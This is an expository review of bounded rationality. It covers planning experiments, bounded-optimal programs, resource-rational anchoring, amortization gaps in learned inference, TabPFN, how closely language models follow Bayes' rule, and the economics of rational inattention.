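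Experiments that let researchers watch each step of thought provide a better test. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review value-of-computation models of how people choose strategies, control their effort, search their memories and plan. They also mention that researchers have begun to train language models with the same formula. The psychologists who developed the planning model tested it in four online experiments and analyzed data from 777 participants.

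In the first experiment, 95 participants moved a cartoon spider through a web to collect points. Each route had three steps, and every location on the way held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. The values were hidden, but participants could click on a location to reveal its value, starting next to the spider and working outwards. Each click made them wait three seconds, and they could stop clicking and move at any time. The clicks represented steps of thought, so the researchers could compare each one with the best policy, which they computed by working through the possible belief states.

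Participants scored 0.92 points less per round than the best policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have. Like the best policy, they usually clicked along whichever route looked best so far. They also tended to stop when one route was well ahead of the runner-up, but they gave this lead a little over a third of the weight that the best policy gives it. The best policy was the closest match for 45 people, and a simpler rule that always explores the most promising route was the closest for 41. The myopic policy scored worse and predicted people's clicks less accurately.

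The second experiment, with 298 participants, varied where the large gains and losses appeared on each route. When the large values were all at the first stop, people tended to check the first stops of different routes. When the large values were all at the end, people followed a route through to its end, as the best policy does. When the values were spread evenly, a simpler rule predicted people's clicks better than the best policy did, which happened in none of the other seven environments across the four experiments.

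People departed from the model most clearly in the third experiment, where 291 participants could click on any stop in any order. When the large values were at the end of the routes, most people checked the end first, as they should. But when the values were spread evenly, they still worked forward from the start. They clicked on a stop after revealing the one before it 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best policy. They lost little by doing this. The same habit appeared when 93 people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices city by city, although they broke it more often when they had more to gain by doing so. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to imagine plans in the order they would carry them out. If so, the model left out the extra effort of planning in a different order.

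These experiments are good evidence that people direct their thinking towards whatever could change their decision. They are weaker evidence that people think the right amount, because the researchers did not measure the cost of a click for each participant. They inferred it from the participant's clicks, so someone who stopped too early would look like someone with a high cost of clicking. The task also kept everything participants had revealed on screen, so they did not have to remember it, and gave them instructions, practice and immediate feedback.

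It is also unclear how people come so close to the best policy. They can't be computing it, since that takes far more work than the planning it is meant to guide. The myopic shortcut would be easy enough to compute, but it does not fit their behaviour. They may learn good planning habits from experience, though researchers don't yet understand how they could learn them so quickly. Any method of deciding how to think also takes thought, and an agent that tried to optimise this as well would face a regress.

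## Bounded optimality, or the best program for a given machine

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The person could pick a figure at once, choose among several ways of working one out, or think about how to make that choice. Each step takes effort, so each raises the question of whether it is worth taking. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, recounts how the economist John Conlisk put the problem in symbols. An agent that counts the cost of thinking should replace its original problem, P, with a larger problem, F(P), that includes this cost. But solving F(P) also takes thought, so the agent should solve F(F(P)) instead, and so on without end. Economists who include the cost of thinking almost always stop at F(P) and assume that it is close enough.

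### Ranking programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that the regress comes from trying to find the best course of thought for each decision. That search also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. They instead rank whole programs, meaning everything the machine runs, including any part that decides how long to think.

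Their definition needs a machine M, a set of environments E that the agent might face, the probability p(E) of each, and a utility function U that scores everything that happens. The value of a program l is its expected score:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when l runs on M in E), summed over all E

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value.

This formula has no separate penalty for thinking. The world keeps changing while the program runs, so a program that thinks for too long, whether about the problem or about its own reasoning, gets a worse result and a lower score. The formula scores programs that reason about their own reasoning in the same way as programs that don't, and the best program is the one with the highest score. The agent never has to justify its way of thinking to itself, so the regress doesn't start.

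In chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. No program can play perfectly under tournament rules. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, and because that number is finite, at least one of them has the highest expected score.

### Sorting the mail

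Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simple machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has several reading rules, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the most accurate rule that has finished.

Suppose the machine has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs only the 7-second rule, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table gives the scores of the main alternatives.

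| Program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 0.21 |

Two programs tie for the best score, and neither uses the most accurate rule. Adding that rule after the 5-second one would change nothing, because it could not finish within 10 seconds.

If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program is the most accurate single rule that can finish by then. When the arrival time is uncertain, running several rules in sequence can do better, because a quick rule provides an answer in case the next letter arrives before a slower rule finishes. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds each. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters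 a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% more on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The proof that these sequences are optimal covers only programs that run rules from a given set one after another, so a different kind of program might do better.

### Allowing for a faster machine

The best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly different one, which makes general results hard to prove. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

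V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. Here n measures how complex an environment is, V\* is a program's worst score in environments of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the same k has to be enough however complex the environment becomes. If k is enormous, the property means little in practice.

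With this allowance, a designer can build one program that works for any pattern of deadlines. The program runs the best rule for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. If the deadline is t seconds, the first stage designed for at least t seconds is designed for less than 2t, and the stages up to and including it take less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes that stage in time.

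With the three rules above, the program runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule. On the faster machine, its answer is right 20% of the time after half a second and 70% of the time after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine, which starts with the first rule, needs 7 seconds to reach an answer that is right 50% of the time. The designer still needs a way to tell the program when to stop, such as a deadline signal or a target accuracy.

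### Thorstad's answer to the regress

Thorstad keeps the decisions separate and judges each by its own standard. An action is rational if no other available action has higher expected utility. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberating, and the same goes for ways of choosing how to deliberate. People probably face only the first few of these levels, because they can't make real choices at the higher ones. Even for someone who could, the best choice at a high level may be not to think at all. The rational choice at each level can be identified without first settling the level above.

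Thorstad illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People take longer over this puzzle, and feel less sure of their answers, than they do with a version that has no trap, so they seem to sense a risk of error. Still, checking every quick answer would take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth. On Thorstad's account, the decision not to check may therefore have been rational, even though the belief and the reasoning that produced it were irrational.

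Thorstad rejects Simon's view that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, because that would make the 10-cent answer rational too. He also rejects the proposal that an action only has to be good enough, since this would allow a house seller to turn down a higher price that came with no drawbacks.

Bounded optimality is a standard for the program that produced the answer about the ball, not for the answer itself. The program meets the standard if it was the best one available. The two accounts are compatible, but Thorstad's can require an agent both to use the best method and to take the best action when no agent could do both. That is acceptable in a standard for judging what someone did, but less helpful to someone building an agent, who has to choose one program.

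### The same idea applied to people

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use bounded optimality to explain how people think, an approach known as resource rationality. The brain takes the place of the machine, and the mental strategies it can carry out take the place of programs. For a single judgement, the best strategy is the h that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

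where the cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort. People don't have to solve this problem themselves. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions.

One bias they explain in this way is anchoring. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Participants who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they have just considered and adjust it too little.

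Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that stopping early may be the best use of limited time. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it at random, with a higher chance of accepting changes that make the estimate more plausible. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters, but most of the improvement comes from the early steps.

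A simplified version shows why. Suppose the starting number is 40 away from the right answer, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the person loses one point for each unit of error. The first step saves 8 points, the second 6.4, and the seventh about 2.1. If the person also loses 2 points for each step, they should stop after seven steps, with the estimate still 8.4 away from the right answer. If they lose 4 points for each step, they should stop after four, 16.4 away. In both cases the estimate errs toward the starting number, so anyone who knows that number can predict the direction of the error.

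Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to these costs. They asked participants to predict when a commuter would catch a bus, given the timetable, some earlier departure times and the moment the commuter reached the stop. In some rounds participants lost points for every second they took, and in some for inaccuracy. The researchers inferred each person's starting point from the pattern of errors and calculated what fraction of the distance from there to the true time the person had covered.

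| | No penalty for error | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

The 24 participants included in the analysis adjusted less when time was expensive and more when errors were expensive, as the model predicts. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which gave participants the starting numbers, but the adjustments were smaller.

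The changes between conditions are better evidence than the percentages. The computer drew each true departure time at random, so even a perfect forecaster would have covered less than the full distance, and some of the shortfall is not due to anchoring. Each cost also had only two levels, so the results cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

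The same mechanism may explain other biases. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a sampling model that also stops early. The model tends to repeat its last belief when it starts from that belief, and it anchors on an outside number when it starts from that number.

### Beliefs that are predictably wrong

Unlike the agent's 0.6 in the earlier bet, the estimate of a person who stops after seven steps is wrong in a predictable direction, even given what they know. A bounded-optimal program can still produce such an estimate, because programs are scored on what they do, and accuracy counts only as far as it improves the score.

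But someone who knew that seven steps always cover 79% of the distance could remove the bias by dividing the total adjustment by 0.79. This isn't possible in the model, where the only operations are proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it. The bias is optimal only for a mind limited to those operations. If people can make the correction with little effort, a better program exists and the bias is a mistake.

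An agent with several tasks has another reason to be less accurate than its machine allows. Suppose the mail sorter has 10 seconds to read two letters and can split the time between them in any way. Running the 5-second rule on both gives an expected score of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for running the 7-second rule on one and the 2-second rule on the other. The best program reads each letter with 50% accuracy, although the machine could reach 70% on either one. Das concludes more generally that an agent built for a wide range of problems may not be the best possible agent for any one of them.

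### Who sets the problems and the limits

A program is optimal only relative to the environments the designer expects. In the mail example, two programs tied for best. If letters start to arrive at random within 4 seconds instead of 10, the program that begins with the 2-second rule scores 0.1, and the one that runs only the 5-second rule scores 0. The definition gave no reason to prefer the safer program, because the designer had assigned these faster arrivals zero probability.

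Das proposes testing agents on problems as close as possible to those they will meet in use. This helps, but the tests can't cover problems nobody has thought of. Russell and Subramanian's program for unknown deadlines gives some protection, but only against surprises about timing, and it needs a faster machine.

The definition also assumes a fixed machine, while real agents can often change their limits. People write things down, and companies buy more computers. Lieder and Griffiths accept that large changes in a person's limits, for example as the brain develops, may mean repeating the analysis. If an agent can buy memory, the designer can treat the purchase as one of the program's possible actions, and the best program will then buy more as long as the extra memory is worth its price. Learning is harder to fit in. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that keeps learning may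 have no stable best program and may have to rewrite itself as its old program becomes obsolete.

More capacity can leave agents worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If players without computational limits play a known number of rounds, they betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation for most of the game, with neither able to gain by switching to another program its machine could run.

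### Whether any behaviour could count as optimal

Any behaviour is the best available on some possible machine, such as one that can do nothing else. This is a serious problem when psychologists apply the idea to people, because they can't look up which operations the brain can perform or how much time and effort each takes. When a model's predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths's method is to revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind and try again. A researcher with enough freedom to revise can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

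Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality is a tool for turning assumptions about the mind into precise models, and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. This answers the charge only if the models can turn out to be wrong, and some have. For example, people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving wait for more evidence than would maximise their reward. Other models have predicted behaviour that nobody had described before. Lieder and colleagues, for example, used a computer to derive the best strategy for choosing between low-stakes gambles when one outcome is much more likely than the rest, which is to check only what each gamble pays in the likeliest outcome and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this strategy for this kind of problem.

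In the strongest tests so far, researchers change a cost and predict the response, as in the bus experiment. Measuring the cost in one task and using it to predict behaviour in another would be a stronger test. Software designers have less trouble determining these costs, because they know what their machines can do and how long each operation takes.

### Finding the best program

Proving that a best program exists doesn't show how to find it, and no one could test every program that fits in 8 megabytes. The search can be hard even in the mail example. If the arrival times follow a simple pattern, a designer can find the best sequence of n rules in about n² or n³ steps. If the pattern can be anything and the designer can only look up the probability of an arrival by each moment, an exact method may need exponentially many look-ups. Approximate methods are much faster.

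Das concludes that bounded optimality moves the burden of rationality from the agent to its designer without removing it. He considers this progress because the designer has to solve the problem only once, while the agent would have to solve it for every decision. He would accept the best known program for realistic problems instead of requiring proof that it is the best possible. Comparing two programs is much easier than searching all of them, so a designer can still use the definition to choose the better one. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's strategies to be perfect, because evolution can't search every possible mind either.

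Russell and Subramanian considered a designer who uses machine learning to train one rule for each running time, then puts the rules in the best order. Suppose each trained rule's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and the designer's estimate of each rule's accuracy is off by at most 0.01. The finished program then scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the best one. This guarantee holds with high probability, but only for kinds of rule that a machine can reliably learn from a manageable number of examples.

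## Learned shortcuts for inference and the error they add

In the mail example, a designer trains the reading rules once and the machine then uses them on every letter. An agent can likewise train a neural network on many examples beforehand, then use it to infer what each new piece of evidence implies in a single pass, rather than working it out afresh. Researchers call this amortized inference because it spreads the computation used in training over every later use. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) compares this to spreading a fixed expense over time in accounting.

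Suppose working out one case takes 10 seconds, training a network takes 100,000 seconds, and each pass through the trained network takes a hundredth of a second. After about 10,000 cases, the network takes less total time, including training. But it adds some error because it uses one mapping for every case. *Everything Is Prediction* calls this error the amortization gap and contrasts the approach with per-instance methods, which solve a new problem for each dataset.

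### A lower bound that an agent can compute

Let x be what an agent observes and z the hidden cause it wants to infer. Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(z | x) as p(x, z) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum that makes exact inference hard. Variational inference avoids this sum by searching a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(z) − log p(z | x) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

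The agent can't compute this divergence directly, since it doesn't know the posterior. But p(x, z) equals p(z | x) × p(x), and substituting this into the definition gives

log p(x) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)), where L(q) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

and E is an average over values of z drawn from q. The left side doesn't depend on q, so anything that raises L(q) lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing L(q) requires only p(x, z), which the agent's model supplies. Because the divergence is never negative, L(q) is never above log p(x), and researchers call it the evidence lower bound.

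A per-instance method searches for the best q each time an observation arrives. A variational autoencoder instead trains an encoder network that takes an observation and outputs a q in one pass. It also trains a decoder network, which models how hidden causes produce observations. Training adjusts both networks to raise the average L(q) over the training examples.

### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

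If q* is the best member of the family for a particular observation, and q is what the encoder actually outputs, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

log p(x) − L(q) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which exists because the family is too simple to contain the posterior. The second is the amortization gap.

In the earlier bet, the true posterior for the first state is about 0.86 after the test has pointed to it. If the agent can express only the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best choice is 0.9, which falls short by 0.008 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the approximation gap. If an encoder trained on many different bets outputs 0.7 here, the total shortfall is 0.081 nats, and the additional 0.073 is the amortization gap. Searching the five values for this one case would remove the amortization gap.

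Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps on three sets of images. They searched separately for the best q for each image, estimated log p(x) with much slower sampling methods, and compared the results with the encoder's output. The table gives average gaps in nats for the simplest family, in which q is a bell curve that treats the hidden variables as independent.

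| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

On the harder images, most of the error came from the encoder. Widening its layers from 200 units to 500 cut the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothing. But a larger encoder fitted the clothing images in the training set too closely and became less reliable on new ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity.

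The approximation gap was small partly because the decoder had adapted to the shortcut. The best simple q fell 1.4 nats short in a digit model trained with the simple family, but about 25 nats short in one trained with a more flexible family. When the agent could use only simple answers, training produced a model of the world in which simple answers were nearly right. A low approximation gap doesn't show that the world is simple, because it measures the distance to the model's own posterior. These were small networks, and Cremer and colleagues could check only 1,000 digits, 1,000 items of clothing and 100 photographs, so the exact shares may not carry over to other systems.

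### World models that infer a hidden state

An agent moving through a building sees only what is in front of it, so it has to infer the rest. DreamerV3, a program that learns to act by practising inside its own neural world model, does this with an encoder. At each step, the model updates its memory from its previous state and action. The encoder combines this memory with the new image to estimate the hidden state, and other networks use that estimate to predict the reward and the next state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that earlier models of this kind inferred the state from the current image alone. Some encoders for sequences still leave out part of the relevant evidence, and *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists examples.

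DreamerV3's encoder runs once per step, so its estimate can have an amortization gap at every step. Each estimate also feeds the next memory, so an error can persist. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, describes another shortcut, which is that Dreamer learns a whole distribution over hidden states but samples only one to start each imagined future. If a ball has gone behind a wall and might come out on either side, the agent imagines only one of the two outcomes. Wong's alternative follows several guesses in parallel, which takes more computation. An agent may not need this to do well. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found strong players whose world models sometimes lost track of the ball.

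### Buying accuracy back at run time

An agent can also use the encoder's output as a first guess and improve it when it has time. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained a network to make these improvements. The network takes as input the direction in which changing q would raise the lower bound, outputs a new q, and repeats. This gave better estimates than a single pass but used more computation.

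Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, refined DreamerV3's state estimates without further training. Starting from the encoder's estimate, the agent imagines the next few steps and measures how far the states it predicts differ from those the encoder would infer from the imagined images. It then adjusts its current estimate to reduce the difference, with a penalty that keeps the new estimate close to the original. This made the model's reconstructions of the images the agent saw more accurate in two 3D navigation tasks and an Atari game.

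The effect on scores was less clear. In a third navigation task, the refined agent averaged 0.66 over all episodes, compared with 0.68 for the default agent. In the 17% of episodes where the default agent scored below 0.5, it averaged 0.19 and the refined agent 0.60. This second comparison overstates the benefit of refinement, because Benfeghoul and colleagues chose those episodes for the default agent's low scores. An agent that was no better overall but failed in different episodes would also have scored much higher on them. The refined agent often did worse where the default agent did well. Refinement helped most when the agent had had little training, and enough further training could produce the same gain.

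Russell and Wefald recommend weighing the value of each computation. Benfeghoul and colleagues did not do this and refined at every step, but they suggest that a later version should detect when the agent is in doubt.

Some neuroscientists think that brains divide inference between fast learned shortcuts and slower computation. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a learned shortcut as a memory of inferences that the brain needs often. Slower inference would then help with unfamiliar scenes, partly hidden objects, and cases where accuracy matters enough to justify the time and energy. In *Hybrid predictive coding*, a model of perception, a fast pass supplies a first guess, slower steps refine it, and the refined answer becomes the training target for the fast pass. In a stable environment, the fast pass gradually becomes accurate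 enough to make the slow steps unnecessary. This would explain why recognising a familiar face feels instant. Both papers propose mechanisms but don't establish that brains use them.

### Networks trained to make Bayesian predictions

A prior-fitted network learns to predict directly, without inferring the hidden cause. A designer trains one by writing a program that generates artificial datasets, hiding some of the answers in each, and adjusting the network to give those answers high probability. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the network's training loss measures its average divergence from the true Bayesian prediction.

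For example, suppose the program draws each coin's chance of heads uniformly from 0 to 1, flips the coin four times and hides the last flip. Among the simulated coins that give two heads in the first three flips, the fourth flip is heads 60% of the time. A network trained to predict the hidden flip therefore gets the best average score by giving heads a probability of 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and the network reaches it without representing the coin's bias. The same reasoning applies to generating programs too complicated to invert. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation needed for learning from test time to a single round of pretraining.

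The best-known example is TabPFN, a neural network that fills in a missing column of a table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables, each generated from a random diagram of causes and effects. It could then make predictions for a new real table in one pass. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest conventional methods did after four hours of tuning. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards, which is as long as tuning the conventional methods on 84 tables, although the hardware was different.

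By September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) could handle a million rows, and it ranked first on seven benchmarks. The company also sells a "Thinking" mode, which uses extra computation on each table. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that the previous version's Thinking mode beat a four-hour automated system by more than 100 points on Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head results, while running ten times faster. On a harder benchmark, the mode added only 20 points to TabPFN-3.5, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Prior Labs keeps the method secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra computation narrows an amortization gap or does something else.

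### Cases that were rare in training

Even a perfect prior-fitted network gives the Bayesian answer only for the program that generated its training data. If every training coin had a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the network should never predict heads with a probability above 0.6, however many heads in a row it observes. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its training data match the task.

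Tests on real tables confirm this. Earlier models of this type did very well when the rows to predict resembled the rows provided, but fell behind tuned conventional methods when the new rows came from a later date or from a group missing from the data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs responded by adding artificial tables in which the test rows come from a different group. TabPFN-3.5 now matches the best conventional methods on such problems for tables of up to 100,000 rows, though tuned conventional networks still lead when the benchmark includes larger tables. Part of the gain may come from other changes, such as making the network about four times larger.

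A network can also do poorly on cases that its training included, if they were rare. Suppose its answers are off by 5 nats on one case in 100,000. This adds only 0.00005 to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. That is a sensible use of a limited network if rare cases matter no more than common ones. But the loss weights errors only by how often a case occurs, whereas an agent's expected utility also depends on what is at stake. A chemical plant's monitoring network could score very well on average and still misread the rare pattern that comes before an explosion.

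### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Unlike TabPFN, language models are not trained on a stated prior. They may still learn something like Bayesian updating, because they learn to predict text, which often requires inferring its hidden causes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any training as assistants and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

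The larger models were still inaccurate. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models a series of 100 coin flips and recorded their probability of heads after each one. The small models stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1 when the flips favoured one side. In another test, the larger models were better at inferring what type of film viewer had produced a set of ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a study of simulated courtroom persuasion, models roughly tracked the Bayesian answer but still deviated from it, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

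Samanta and colleagues took each answer straight from the model's next-word probabilities, with no intermediate reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested what extra computation adds. They invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, put every relevant probability in the prompt, and asked models for the probability of each class after each result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it the wrong probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer, and the best one, Gemma 4 31B, matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

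In a harder version, the answer had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and chose a suitable simulation method, but it could not run the simulation and sometimes made up the results. Once it could write and run code, it matched the reference answer, so here too an agent recovered accuracy by working out the specific case.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 90% and above 95%. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that starts each conversation from scratch has no single set of beliefs to keep consistent, which is a problem for any agent that splits its work across many conversations.

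Reasoning has helped less where the prompt doesn't supply the probabilities. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models that searched for good experimental conditions, such as temperature and ingredients. Reasoning models gave too much weight to new data and too little to prior knowledge, and no version matched the best statistical method on average. In the protein test, the prompt specified exactly how strongly each result counted for each class. A model choosing laboratory conditions has to judge this itself, and running code can't correct a bad judgement.

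## Rational inattention and the price of information

Training makes a network most accurate on the cases that are most common in its training data, whether or not those cases matter. An agent that could choose where to be accurate would serve its goals better. In papers from 1998 and 2003, the economist Christopher Sims set out a theory of how such an agent would choose. He wanted to explain why people and firms react slowly and erratically to freely available news. His answer, restated in *Rational Inattention* (Sims 2006), is that people have a limited capacity for turning information into action and must divide it among all the things they are unsure about.

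In this theory, known as rational inattention, an agent can observe any signal it likes about the state of the world, x, before it chooses an action, y. The signal can be sharp or vague, and it can concern any aspect of x. The agent pays for the mutual information between the signal and the state, at an information price of λ per nat. Paying to tell apart two cases that it would treat alike is a waste, so each signal leads to a different action, and the action itself reveals what the agent learned. The agent therefore chooses how y should depend on x so as to maximise

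E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(y; x)

where U is its payoff and I is mutual information. Sims gave his agents a fixed capacity, like an internet connection that carries so many bits per second, and λ was what a little more capacity would be worth to them. Most later models fix λ and let the agent buy as much information as it wants.

### Matching an unknown number

Suppose the agent must pick a number y to match an unknown x, and loses r(x − y)². Its beliefs about x form a bell curve with variance σ². After seeing a signal, its best choice is the average of its new beliefs, and its expected loss is r times the variance that remains, s. Cutting the variance from σ² to s takes at least ½ ln(σ²/s) nats. A bell-shaped signal achieves this minimum, because a bell curve is the most uncertain distribution with a given variance. The agent then chooses s to minimise

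r s + (λ/2) ln(σ²/s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = λ/(2r), so the share of the variance left unresolved is λ/(2rσ²). If this ratio exceeds 1, the agent learns nothing and the share is 1. Engineers use the same mathematics to find the fewest bits needed to describe a signal to a given tolerance.

With rσ² = 4 and λ = 2, the agent acquires ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, or one bit, which leaves a quarter of the prior variance. This bit costs 1.39 and reduces the expected loss from 4 to 1. A second bit would also cost 1.39 but would reduce the loss by only 0.75. The marginal value of information is highest at the start, at 2rσ² = 8 per nat, so the agent acquires none when λ is 8 or more.

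The remaining variance, λ/(2r), doesn't depend on σ², so an agent that starts out more uncertain acquires more information and ends up exactly as uncertain as one that started out less uncertain. In the example, the agent's choice moves on average by three-quarters of any change in x, plus random error. It underreacts because it gives some weight to its prior belief.

Squared loss makes an error of a given size equally bad at every value of x, but with other payoffs, agents attend to some values more closely than others. For instance, someone checking a bank balance should read it more carefully if it is negative, since fees may follow. In Sims's example, a person divides uncertain wealth between spending now and spending later. If running short is very painful, costly information makes the person save more than they would with full knowledge. An impatient person who is indifferent to risk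 also saves when information is costly, but only because they can't tell how much they have to spend.

### Why prices adjust slowly

A firm must set its price without knowing its ideal price, which depends on its own conditions, such as the cost of its materials, and on economy-wide conditions, such as monetary policy. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review a model in which firms attend to the two kinds of conditions separately, so the formula applies to each. Suppose r = 1, λ = 2, and the firm's own conditions contribute a variance of 10 to its ideal price while economy-wide conditions contribute 2. The firm leaves a tenth of the first variance unresolved and half of the second. Its price then moves by 90% of a change in the ideal price caused by its own conditions, but by only 50% of one caused by economy-wide conditions. If the economy-wide variance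 were 1 or less, the firm would ignore economy-wide conditions. This could explain why individual prices change a lot while the general price level responds sluggishly to monetary policy.

The firm's price adjusts with a delay because its estimate depends partly on what it already expected. In the simplest version with many periods, the estimate each period is K times the new signal plus (1 − K) times the previous expectation. If K is one half and the ideal price rises permanently by 10%, the firm's price has risen on average by 5% after one period, 7.5% after two and 8.75% after three. Economists had already explained slow price adjustment by assuming that changing a price is costly or that news arrives late. Sims objects that these explanations need elaborate assumptions to match the data, while a limit on attention needs far fewer.

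The contrast between the two kinds of news depends on assuming that firms attend to them separately. A firm that could observe any signal would track its ideal price directly and respond equally to both causes of a change. Maćkowiak and his co-authors answer that the result is similar if firms watch ordinary figures such as sales or the wage bill, because these depend mostly on the firm's own conditions. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* also cites some direct evidence, a 2024 study by Afrouzi, who found that firms with fewer competitors pay less attention to the wider economy, in line with survey evidence. In his model, this makes changes in monetary policy affect output more.

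### Choosing among separate options

Many decisions are between a few distinct options. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this case in 2015. Let vᵢ be the true payoff of option i, and let Pᵢ be how often the agent picks i on average, across all the states it thinks possible. When the payoffs are v, the agent picks i with probability

Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

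To pick an option more often than usual in a particular state, the agent needs information about that state. Each further small increase in Pᵢ(v) costs λ ln(Pᵢ(v)/Pᵢ) per unit of probability. The agent does best when payoff minus this cost is the same for every option it ever picks, and solving that condition gives the formula.

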